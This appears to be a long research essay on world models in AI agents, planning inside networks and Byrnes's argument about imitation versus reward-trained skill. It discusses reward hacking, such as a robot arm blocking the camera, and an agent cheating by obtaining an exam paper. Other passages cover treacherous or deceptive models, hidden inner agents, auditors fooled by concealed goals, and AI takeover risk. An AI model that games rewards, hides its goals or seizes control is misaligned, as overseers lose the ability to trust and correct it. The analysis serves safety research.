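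Unlike the theorem's agents, LLM agents choose actions partly at random and rarely see the whole state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents with both features, if δ is below one half. The extension depends on odd goals. They have no deadline, so after its first choice the agent can move at random and still succeed as often as any agent could. It can also achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that the result need not hold if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) relaxes a different condition. It assumes that the agent is competent on average over a range of tasks, and derives only a partial world model.

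Richens and colleagues explicitly say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one, so the theorem also doesn't show that an agent plans. An enormous lookup table with a good action for every goal and situation would meet the theorem's conditions without planning.

It also does not show that people can read the agent's own representation of the world. In the lever example, the investigator already had a list of states and actions and recovered only the probabilities connecting them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) asks whose variables a recovered model would use, and lists recovering world models from behavior as an open problem.

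Richens and colleagues hope that recovered models will help people audit capable agents, since the models become more accurate as the agents become more capable. But the procedure assumes that the agent is pursuing the goal it was given. A robot that avoids a corridor may believe the corridor is blocked, or it may have its own reason to stay out. *Math for AI safety* notes that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model from behavior alone, because many combinations of the two produce the same behavior. The method can therefore give the wrong answer for an agent that secretly pursues a different goal, which is the kind of agent an auditor would most want to understand.

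Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, use more information than behavior. They take a model-free agent's value estimates for several goals and solve for the world model that would make those estimates consistent:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g) ]

Q(s, a, g) is the value the agent assigns to action a in state s when pursuing goal g, and the sum covers every possible next state s′. The investigators know everything in the equation except the probabilities P, and one goal may not be enough to determine them. For example, in a maze with one exit, two squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so the investigators can't tell from an action's value which of the two it leads to. Each additional goal adds another equation for P.

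In a small grid world called FourRooms, one goal was enough to recover an almost perfect model when movement was predictable. The researchers used 4 goals when wind disturbed the agent's movement and 20 when the agent could teleport. They also trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to four kinds of target position, then extracted its world model and trained new policies entirely inside that model. The new policies were nearly optimal at reaching target speeds, which the original agent had never been rewarded for. A model-free agent's values can therefore contain knowledge useful for goals far from its training. The experiment doesn't show that the original agent could have used this knowledge for such goals, because only the new policies were tested on them.

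### Planning in a network without a planner

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The agent has no world model or search procedure. Its network has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and it updates these numbers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained it with model-free reinforcement learning for 250 million steps. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and used them to choose actions.

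The first experiments used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal numbers. Some probes predicted the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto a given square. Others predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The probes far outperformed similar classifiers given only the board. With 160 parameters each, they were too small to work out a solution themselves, so the network must already have contained information about its future moves.

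When the researchers drew these predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles the network started with an obvious but blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one that worked. It extended several routes at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The researchers also made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' predictions improved during these rounds, as one would expect if the network was refining a plan.

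Finally, they changed the plans. They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives the success rates for each layer, with random patterns of similar size for comparison.

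| Layer changed | Walking route | Walking, random pattern | Box route | Box, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the agent acts on its internal plans, because changing a plan changed what the agent did over a whole puzzle. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker and relies more on individual examples. The network was also unusually easy to study, because its internal numbers are arranged in the same grid as the puzzle and a plan consists of simple movements. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

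The result shows that an agent can plan even if its design doesn't include a planner. This matters for LLM agents because RLVR is also mostly model-free, but we can't infer from a Sokoban network whether current LLMs plan internally.

### LLM agents that consult a text world model

An LLM has another way to acquire a world model, because a great deal of text records what people did and what happened next. In a transcript of someone working at a computer terminal, for example, predicting the person's commands trains the LLM to act as a policy, while predicting the computer's responses trains it as a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) makes the general point that the same next-token objective can teach both abilities, depending on what the model has to predict.

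Some LLM agents use these predictions. According to *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), a method called RAP treats reasoning as planning with the LLM's internal world model. Imagine-then-Plan uses a learned world model to generate possible futures and adjusts how far ahead it predicts. Developers have also built text simulators that help web-browsing agents plan or check their actions.

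Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, describe two separate world models for computer work. Developers trained Code World Model on records of programs running and of people or agents using a terminal. Qwen-AgentWorld, released in June 2026, simulates seven kinds of environment, including terminals and graphical interfaces. Both predict the next observation from everything that has happened so far:

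predicted oₜ₊₁ = M(o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, aₜ)

Here each o is an observation and each a is an action, such as a command. Suppose an agent proposes deleting a folder to free up disk space. The surrounding program sends the command and the session history to the world model, which writes what the terminal would probably display. If the prediction shows that an important file would disappear, the agent can propose something else before anything happens on the real computer. To look further ahead, the program adds the predicted output to the history and has the world model predict the result of the next command.

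This agent predicts the outcome of its action before acting, as MuZero does, but its predictions are text that a person can read. It needs no value function, because the LLM can read the prediction and decide whether to continue. This check is reliable only if the prediction is accurate, and Imgrund and colleagues found that attackers can often make these models predict wrongly. Developers can also use a text world model only as a practice environment during training, which is how Dreamer 3 uses its own world model.

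### A world model with no goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed in 2025 to build a powerful world model without an agent. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories to explain observations, and its inference system would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty.

In principle, the system would find the probability of an answer by averaging over theories:

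P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) · P(theory | data)

Suppose someone asks whether a chemical process will cause an explosion. Under a theory with a probability of 0.9, the risk is 1 percent, and under a rival theory with a probability of 0.1, it is 50 percent. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9 percent. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report 1 percent, understating the risk by a factor of almost six.

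Bengio and his co-authors intended the Scientist AI to help with scientific research and to act as a guardrail for agents. An agent would submit a proposed action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a surrounding program would block the action if the estimate was above a set limit. In the chemical example, a limit of 2 percent would stop the process.

A base model doesn't pursue outcomes in the world either, but it predicts what people would write, including their mistakes and lies, whereas the Scientist AI is supposed to estimate what is true. Bengio and co-authors also worry that a system trained to imitate people could pick up human goals, such as self-preservation. They reported no finished system in their 2025 proposal. Averaging over all plausible theories of anything as complicated as a hospital or an economy would be extremely hard.

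Richens and colleagues group the Scientist AI proposal with "passive oracles", which they describe as essentially world models. They point out that an accurate world model can be used to find good policies for any well-defined objective without more data from the environment. So a Scientist AI could be harmless as built and still become part of a dangerous agent. Someone would only have to write a program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carries out that action. The proposal's safety therefore depends partly on who has access to the system and what they connect it to.

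### Four questions about an agent

"Model-based" combines several properties, and an agent can have some without the others. The Sokoban network plans without a separate world model, and a Scientist AI would have a world model but pursue no goals. An LLM agent with a text simulator predicts outcomes explicitly but may have learned most of its skills from people. The answers to four questions describe an agent better than the label does, and the table gives those answers for five designs. The last row describes the kind of agent that Silver and Sutton forecast.

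| Design | Does competence come mainly from human data or from reward? | Are predicted outcomes scored explicitly? | Is intermediate reasoning in language? | Do the weights change during use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Human data | No | Only if the text it writes includes reasoning | No |
| RLVR-trained LLM agent | Human data first, then reward; the balance varies | Not by a built-in component, though it may compare outcomes in its chain of thought | Largely, but some may remain internal | Usually not |
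| MuZero | Reward | Yes, by predicted reward and value | No | No, once training ends |
| JEPA planner | Neither; mainly recorded video and movements | Yes, by distance from the goal | No | Usually not |
| Proposed experience-trained agent | Reward | Yes, if it plans as proposed | Not necessarily | Yes |

The first question has no clear answer for the JEPA planner. People recorded or collected much of its data, but the planner uses that data to learn how things move and need not copy what people choose to do. The answers can also change without a new architecture. If a developer gives an LLM agent a simulator and a program that scores the predicted results, the answer to the second question becomes yes, though most of the agent's skill still comes from human text.

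### Is "reinforcement learning" too broad a category?

Researchers have a similar disagreement about "reinforcement learning". Some regard it as a way of stating a problem and not as a technique. On this view, almost any training counts if something scores a system's outputs and adjusts the system to raise the score. Even pretraining can be put in this form. Treat the next token as an action, and give a reward of 1 if it matches the token x in the training text and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then π(x), the probability that the model gives to the right token, and its gradient is

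∇π(x) = π(x) · ∇log π(x)

Ordinary pretraining follows ∇log π(x), so for any single token it pushes the weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning, but by a different amount. The two methods become identical if the reward is 1/π(x) instead of 1 and is held constant during the update.

Researchers who make this argument conclude that the label is a poor guide to risk. They think risk depends more on how much freedom training leaves the system to find its own solution. A warehouse robot has very little freedom if it earns reward at each moment for matching a person's recorded movements. If it earns reward only when a parcel reaches the right shelf, it might learn to carry the parcel, throw it, or knock over anything in its way.

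Others define reinforcement learning more narrowly, as a method for cases where some outputs are better than others but nobody can supply the right one, so the system has to experiment. This definition excludes pretraining, because the text contains the right next token. The distinction matters for safety because developers can guess roughly how a base model will continue a news article, but they can't tell from AlphaZero's code which move it will make, only that the move will probably help it win.

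The two positions partly overlap. Those who find the category too broad accept that MuZero has more freedom to find surprising solutions than an LLM trained with RLHF. They add that trial and error almost never finds a rare, distant reward without guidance, such as a world model or frequent intermediate rewards, and that this guidance makes the result easier to anticipate. Defenders of the narrower meaning reply that a system can have enough guidance to succeed and still surprise its designers, as MuZero does at chess. The rules of chess limit how surprising its solutions can be, but the two sides still disagree about agents that learn a model of the open world, where no fixed rules limit the solutions they might find.

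## Skill learned from people and skill learned from reward

Some researchers think the safety of an agent depends above all on whether it became competent by copying people or by learning from reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, argues this in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). (ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.) His argument has five steps:

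1. An AI that does something impressive either learned it by imitating people or found it by searching for actions that achieve an objective.
2. Today's LLMs get nearly all their skill from imitation.
3. Imitating people brings human dispositions along with human skills.
4. Going far beyond human knowledge requires the search for actions that achieve an objective.
5. An AI that gets its skill from such a search will disregard people, unless its designers find a way to prevent this.

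If all five are right, an AI that goes far beyond human knowledge will be dangerous by default, no matter how well current LLMs behave. Byrnes agrees with most alignment researchers that today's chatbots are probably not hiding a ruthless plan. But he expects model-based reinforcement learning agents to replace them. These agents would learn somewhat like a brain and have more in common with MuZero than with an LLM.

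### Two sources of skill

Random actions almost never achieve anything difficult, so an AI that builds a successful company must have some way of finding the right ones. Byrnes argues that only two explanations work in practice. The AI may have preferences about the future and search for actions that will satisfy them, as in reinforcement learning and planning with a model. Byrnes calls this consequentialism. Or the AI may have learned to predict what a skilled person would do, and do what it predicts.

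An LLM writes by sampling from the same probabilities it learned for predicting text, so its predictions turn directly into actions. Byrnes points out that people need a further step. Someone who can predict what a friend will say has learned about sounds, but to say it herself she would have to send commands to her larynx. People copy each other only when something makes them want to. For example, a teenager is more likely to take up skateboarding if someone he admires does it, and less likely if someone he despises does.

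An agent that learned only from reward would be less likely to adopt the goals of the people it observes. Byrnes imagines an observer with no social instincts who sees a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue without already wanting some. In the same way, watching kind people would teach a reward-trained agent how they behave without making it kind.

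Commenters on the 2026 essay asked whether imitation and consequentialism are the only possible sources of skill. One noted that people constantly learn from observations that surprise them, which is neither copying nor an obviously dangerous pursuit of outcomes. Another defended the list, arguing that people have worked on AI for decades without finding a third method that works. Existing systems such as Dreamer 4 and LLMs trained with RLVR also combine the two sources, so the argument depends on how much each contributes.

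### How much of an LLM's skill comes from imitation

Byrnes says that when a current LLM produces something skillful, 99 percent of the explanation is that a person would write it under similar circumstances, and 1 percent is later training. He supports this with a "somewhat-made-up example" of someone asking an LLM for a difficult mathematical proof. The first two columns of the table give his figures, and the others show two ways to measure what each stage of training added.

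| Stage | Probability of a correct proof | Gain in bits | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialization | 10⁻⁵⁰ | | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 | 0.1 |
| After RLHF | 1% | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| After RLVR | 30% | 4.9 | 29 |

One bit is a doubling of the probability:

gain in bits = log₂(probability after / probability before)

RLVR raises the probability from 1 to 30 percent, a gain of log₂(30), or about 4.9 bits. The three stages add up to about 164 bits. Pretraining supplies 95 percent of that total, so Byrnes's own example supports that figure rather than 99 percent. The difference hardly matters because the numbers are invented, but the choice of measure does matter.

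Bits measure how far training has narrowed the choice among all possible outputs. Nearly all possible outputs are gibberish, so a large part of the 156 bits may reflect learning to write mathematical English at all. The result also depends heavily on the length of the proof. A random network that chooses evenly among 100,000 tokens has a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability of writing a particular sequence of 10 tokens, but 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ for a sequence of 1,000. If the starting probability were 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, pretraining would supply more than 99.9 percent of the bits, even with RLHF and RLVR unchanged.

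The ranking reverses when measured in percentage points, because RLVR supplies 29 of the 30 points and pretraining almost none. Percentage points are closer to what a user cares about, since a model that is right once in a thousand attempts is useless without a way to recognize the correct attempt.

A few bits can also change an agent's behavior a lot. In the earlier example of the agent that had to raise a student's exam score, reward training under a weak KL penalty raised the probability of obtaining the exam paper beforehand from 1 to 80 percent. That is a gain of 6.3 bits, less than the 8.2 bits that RLHF and RLVR together add in Byrnes's example. By this measure, an agent could get 95 percent of its skill from human text and still cheat because of reward training.

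Byrnes's second reason for his estimate is that RLHF uses far less computing power than pretraining, and its KL penalty limits how much the model changes. He grants that RLVR uses more computing power, but thinks most of it goes into generating attempts, with relatively few updates to the weights. In 2025 he wrote that this might stop being true if developers scaled up RLVR, and that people should then worry more about deceptive LLMs. A commenter on the 2026 essay argued that reward already accounts for a growing share of LLM training, so papers from 2025 may not stay relevant for long. The objection is reasonable but hard to quantify, because Byrnes gives no figures for the share and developers rarely publish any.

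### Does RLVR add ability or select it?

Another approach is to test what an LLM can do before and after RLVR. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

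With Byrnes's figures, an LLM that finds the proof 0.1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 attempts. If RLVR only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up with the trained model as the number of attempts, k, increases. If RLVR teaches something new, the trained model should solve some problems that the base model never solves.

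Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RLVR-trained versions of the same models, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each mathematics problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed the same pattern.

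The team also applied RLVR to a 7-billion-parameter base model and measured it along the way. These are its results on the problems it trained on:

| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The model became four times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the range of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. Another trained model solved 19 of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and its base model had solved those 19 and four more.

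A model can also reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck, especially with a thousand attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues took an easier problem set and read the reasoning on the problems that a model got right less than 5 percent of the time. The base model had solved 25 of these, and its reasoning was sound in at least one attempt on 24 of them. Lucky successes are even less likely in programming, because a wrong program rarely passes every unit test.

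By contrast, distillation, which trains a student LLM to imitate the chains of thought of a stronger teacher, raised the number of problems the student could solve at every value of k. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which its developers had trained partly with RLVR, so the student was imitating an LLM that had learned partly from reward. This complicates Byrnes's account, because imitation brings human dispositions only to the extent that the copied behavior is human.

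*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and co-authors, reached the opposite conclusion from Yue and colleagues. According to the summary by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), it argues that longer reinforcement learning lets an LLM solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

A later version, ProRL v2, was among 20 reward-trained LLMs that Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared with the models they started from. Every test limits how many tokens an LLM can write, so a model can improve its score just by finishing more often. Yang separated this from the other causes:

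change in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach

Finishing is the part of the gain that comes from answering more often before the tokens run out, and reliability is the part that comes from being right more often after finishing. Suppose the starting model finishes 60 percent of its attempts and gets half of those right, for a score of 30 percent. After training, it finishes 80 percent and gets 55 percent of those right, for a score of 44 percent. Finishing accounts for 11 points of the gain (0.2 × 0.55) and reliability for 3 points (0.6 × 0.05). Reach is the trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the trained model did the same.

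On physics problems, finishing contributed an average of 1.7 points across the 20 models, reliability 2.6 and reach 0.3. Reach contributed no more than 2.1 points on any of the four sets of problems. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and the result held up for only about five of them (3.5 percent) after further sampling or a reading of the solution. At the 8,000-token limit used in its training, ProRL v2's entire gain on physics came from finishing.

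Training helped the models finish more often, mostly without adding knowledge that the starting models lacked. Yang selected problems on which training had helped models finish within 4,000 tokens. The trained models scored 68 percent on these and the starting models 44 percent, but the starting models reached 80 percent when allowed 64,000 tokens.

This is evidence against a strong reading of *ProRL* but does not refute it. Eight attempts are far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in the earlier experiments, and most of the 20 models had trained mainly on mathematics. Their starting models had already learned to write long chains of thought, so they may have gained some of the effects of reward earlier, through distillation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller test with a result similar to Yang's. The test used 29 school mathematics problems that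 an LLM got right only after reinforcement learning, and the original model could solve all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts. However, the paper also concludes that sustained training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

One reason RLVR might add so little is that it can strengthen only solutions that the LLM already finds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that the problems that most require new reasoning therefore provide no signal. The LLM might get around this by learning skills from easier problems and combining them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR does this, combining simple steps that the base model could already perform into complex chains of reasoning that it lacked.

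Abdulsalam and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. They invented a puzzle in which they could check every step. Each rule replaces a string of letters with a single letter, and the model has to reduce a long string to one target letter. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The researchers pretrained a small network from scratch on chains of steps that each applied one rule. Then they trained it with a reward for ending on the right letter in the right format, whether or not the steps in between were valid.

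The model could write at most 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. It needed shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", but the pretraining data contained none. The pretrained model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest problems. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. Shortcuts became more common after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by about 12,500 the model used them more often than single rules.

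For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but then stalled, having picked up many invalid shortcuts. A successful attempt can contain a bad step that happened to do no harm, and a model trained to imitate the attempt learns that step too. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so the model becomes less likely to take steps that are common in failures.

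The team then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter LLM, which had to simplify logic circuits. It first learned from examples to remove one gate at a time. It was then tested at four increasing levels of difficulty, where the circuits were too long for this method, and it rarely solved them even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at the respective levels within 16 attempts. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that its training had never demonstrated or required.

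The difficulty in both experiments came from the token limit. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved more of the problems one rule at a time, and Yang's method would then count part of the gain as finishing. Even so, training with reward produced shortcuts that no example had shown the model. The model built them from steps it had learned in pretraining, and it rarely found them if its pretraining data contained few sequences of one reduction after another.

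The experiments support Byrnes's claim for small, openly available models that answer self-contained questions. RLVR mostly made these models more reliable at what they could already do. But for an agent, reliability can matter as much as new ability. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 percent per step, it will succeed 37 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues also expect that agents that interact with an environment over many turns could have new experiences to learn from, which single questions do not provide. None of these experiments tested the leading LLMs, whose developers can afford much longer reinforcement learning.

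### Do human dispositions come with the skill?

Byrnes thinks LLMs acquire human habits, beliefs and desires because these underlie the human behavior they imitate. A person who acts kindly usually isn't doing so as the first step of a ruthless plan, so an LLM that imitates kind people probably isn't either.

Byrnes divides a base model's behavior into three parts. Some of it is nice and stays nice, some is nice until an opportunity for betrayal arises, and the rest is incoherent or unpleasant. RLHF removes most of the incoherent and unpleasant behavior. Raters can't tell lasting niceness from the treacherous kind, so RLHF leaves the proportion between them unchanged. That proportion is favorable because it comes from human text. RLVR then rewards success by any means, which in Byrnes's view makes treacherous behavior more common.

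Byrnes's account is a sketch without measurements, and he calls it oversimplified. He bases his claim about the effect of RLVR partly on theory and partly on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier LLMs. He also admits that imitation does not always generalize in a human way, and mentions the death threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made. LLMs learn from fiction and data dumps as well as from records of ordinary human behavior.

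In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter make a more formal case for imitation. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so a more advanced one should be less likely to do this.

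Cohen and Hutter then reply to six arguments that an imitator could become dangerous anyway. In several, part of the network takes over the rest. According to one, an imitator that can predict human planning must contain a planner, which might find that seizing power is the best way to achieve its goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. To predict how a manager would set up a computer factory, the network may have to work out which emails she would send, but that calculation doesn't send them. People also plan a little lazily, so predicting their plans doesn't require a planner that would use every available resource.

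Another argument is that "achieve X" is a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would", so a network might learn the simpler rule and then pursue X without limit. Cohen and Hutter respond that the training data rule this out, because no person has ever taken over the world to make sure of achieving a goal.

A third worry is that a hidden agent inside the network could imitate people during training and pursue its own aims afterwards. Cohen and Hutter think training would gradually remove such an agent. Its only use during training would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating, and a component that always approved would do that equally well. The agent would also have little reason to think its choices affected anything beyond the current calculation. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive.

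The reasoning applies to an AI that only imitates people, so it covers an RLVR-trained LLM agent at most partly. It also compares an imitator with individual people. A company that ran a million fast copies of one person would have powers that no individual has had, so history is a weaker guide to what it would do. The conclusion is also limited to extinction, and people do plenty of lesser harm. Cohen and Hutter share Byrnes's concern about reward. They note that a reinforcement learner may understand perfectly well what people want, but it selects its actions to maximize reward.

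Optimists about LLMs reply that because an LLM starts from human text, further training by reward could teach it to pursue outcomes while it keeps aims like a person's. Byrnes accepts that RLHF, with its KL penalty, is only a "gentle thumb on the scale", but expects that an LLM capable of superintelligence would need much more selection for competence and would keep much less of what it learned from text.

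Byrnes compares RLVR to an exchange rate, with developers getting more competence in return for accepting more treacherous behavior. Repairing faulty tests so that an LLM can't pass by cheating would improve the rate. He doesn't know whether RLVR can add competence without adding any treacherous behavior. So even in his account, the danger from RLVR depends on how developers design the training as well as how much of it they do.

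### Can an imitator go beyond human knowledge?

Byrnes sees two ways superintelligence could arrive. LLMs may always depend on imitation, in which case he thinks they will never get far beyond human knowledge and some other kind of AI eventually will. Or developers may find a way for LLMs to surpass it by a wide margin, which he believes would require giving them the full power of consequentialism. He considers the first more likely but expects ruthless AI in both cases, so he does not regard staying with LLMs as a solution.

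Critics of the essay objected that people invent things, so a good enough imitator of people would too. People developed writing and science without anyone giving them training data, they argued, so an AI that could never have done so would be a bad imitator.

Byrnes answered that LLMs imitate what people are like at a given moment, not how they change. Suppose an LLM is trained on the diaries of 1,000 people who spend a month learning category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Byrnes expects it to learn category theory along with typical beginner mistakes, so it could write like a beginner or like someone with a month's study. But he doesn't think it would learn the process of improvement well enough to develop a field that nobody has invented. His critic replied that this is a weakness of current LLMs, not necessarily of imitation itself. Neither side cited an experiment that would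 settle the question.

Byrnes illustrated the disagreement with a thought experiment in which millions of LLMs spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box containing a virtual world, with no new human data. He asked whether they would make progress comparable to what humanity has achieved since 30,000 BC.

Byrnes believes this is impossible for LLMs as they exist today. One change he considers is having them store their discoveries as text and read them when needed. But he thinks LLMs handle large amounts of interrelated material badly if their weights contain nothing like it, and that after a few centuries entire sciences would exist only as text.

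One commenter wondered whether people who forgot everything after an hour could still make progress by taking careful notes. Byrnes was sure they couldn't. He asked readers to imagine a long series of people from before linear algebra was invented, each working on it for an hour and leaving notes for the next. Linear algebra has many interlocking concepts, such as matrices, determinants and eigenvectors, so each newcomer would need far more than an hour to understand the existing ideas well enough to add to them, no matter how good the notes were or how many people took part.

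Byrnes concludes that the LLMs in the box would have to update their weights, which requires some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, he argues, their errors would accumulate until the system went wrong. They would need some ground truth to correct them, which he says amounts to an objective function. Over the centuries, updates based on that objective would outweigh what the LLMs had learned from human text, and they would lose the niceness that came from it.

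A critic who hopes to keep LLMs human-like disagreed with this last step. The critic argued that developers could keep training for good character throughout the process, so that its influence never disappears. The LLMs could also check their own updates against their existing values, much as people interpret new experiences in light of their values and often strengthen those values by doing so. People also often notice when a smaller goal they have set conflicts with what they care about. The critic thought this approach had an over 50 percent chance of working, but was less confident about superintelligence.

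This proposal depends on whether the LLMs can judge their own character accurately after thousands of years of change, which nobody has tested. But Byrnes's conclusion also assumes that every kind of ground truth is an objective that an agent pursues in the world. Mathematicians in the box could keep only the theorems that pass a proof checker, as AlphaProof did. The checker would prevent errors from accumulating and would not reward the LLMs for manipulating anyone. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would likewise choose among theories by how well they explain the data. The LLMs would still have to decide what to study, what to build and how to share resources, and tests like these can't settle those questions. Mathematics might therefore progress without a ruthless agent, even if running a civilization requires one.

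The box also leaves people out of the process, which may not happen in practice. In a reply to the 2025 essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that if a MuZero-like approach becomes dominant, he thinks the change will probably be gradual, with LLMs as a component. He expects weaker versions to come before the most capable ones, and thinks much of the work on RLHF, interpreting networks and controlling untrusted AI would carry over. He agrees with Byrnes that MuZero and LLMs can differ greatly in how hard they are to align.

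If going far beyond human knowledge requires pursuing an objective, the danger depends on whether such an agent would disregard people. Byrnes expects it to do so by default, because reinforcement learning and planning find actions that score well by any available means. He regards humans as a partial exception, since evolution gave them social instincts as well as the ability to pursue goals. Designers could in principle write a reward function with a similar effect, but he thinks no one yet knows how.

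## Where an agent's goals come from and how rewards go wrong

A reward function has to turn what someone wants into a number that a program can compute. A user can give an LLM agent a task without doing this, by writing "organize a Valentine's Day party". The LLM has already learned from human text what a party is and that nobody would want the agent to steal supplies for it. A model-based RL agent might have learned just as much about parties, because its world model has to predict them, but the agent will pursue only what it learned to value in training.

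The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, writing when GPT-4 was among the best models, think this makes LLM agents much safer than agents trained by reward. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town in which an LLM made every resident's decisions. A program kept each resident's goals, observations and plans as English sentences and gave the LLM the relevant ones when the resident had to act. One resident, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election. He campaigned without anyone having to design a reward for it, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

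### Goals stated in words

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that stating goals in words avoids two common failures. In reward hacking, which they call reward misspecification, an agent earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend. In goal misgeneralization, the designers reward the right thing, but the agent learns to pursue something else that went along with it in training. They give these examples:

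| Intended task | What happened in training | What the agent did | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a red Lego brick on a blue one | Reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside | Turned the red brick upside down | Reward hacking |
| Win a boat race | Reward came from hitting targets along the course | Circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets | Reward hacking |
| Grasp a ball | People judged success through a camera | Held its arm between the camera and the ball | Reward hacking |
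| Open chests with keys | There were many chests and few keys | Collected more keys than it needed when keys were plentiful | Goal misgeneralization |
| Find the cheese in a maze | The cheese was usually in the upper right corner | Went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere | Goal misgeneralization |
| Collect apples and avoid monsters | Shields protected the agent from the many monsters | Kept collecting shields when there were no monsters | Goal misgeneralization |

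When an agent is rewarded for opening a chest, it has usually just picked up a key, so the reward strengthens both habits. Money and power are useful for almost any goal, just as keys are useful for opening chests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore worry that an agent unable to tell means from ends might come to value power for its own sake.

An LLM agent told to open chests would collect only the keys it needed, because the LLM understands what keys are for. A user can also clear up ambiguities left by the training environment. In one experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it tended to choose the gem. Color and shape had always gone together in training, so the reward could not show which one mattered. A user could tell an LLM agent whether to look for the color or the shape.

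Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimate how much this reduces the risk of catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith had put the risk that people permanently lose control of human-level AI, if someone develops it, at about 10 percent:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

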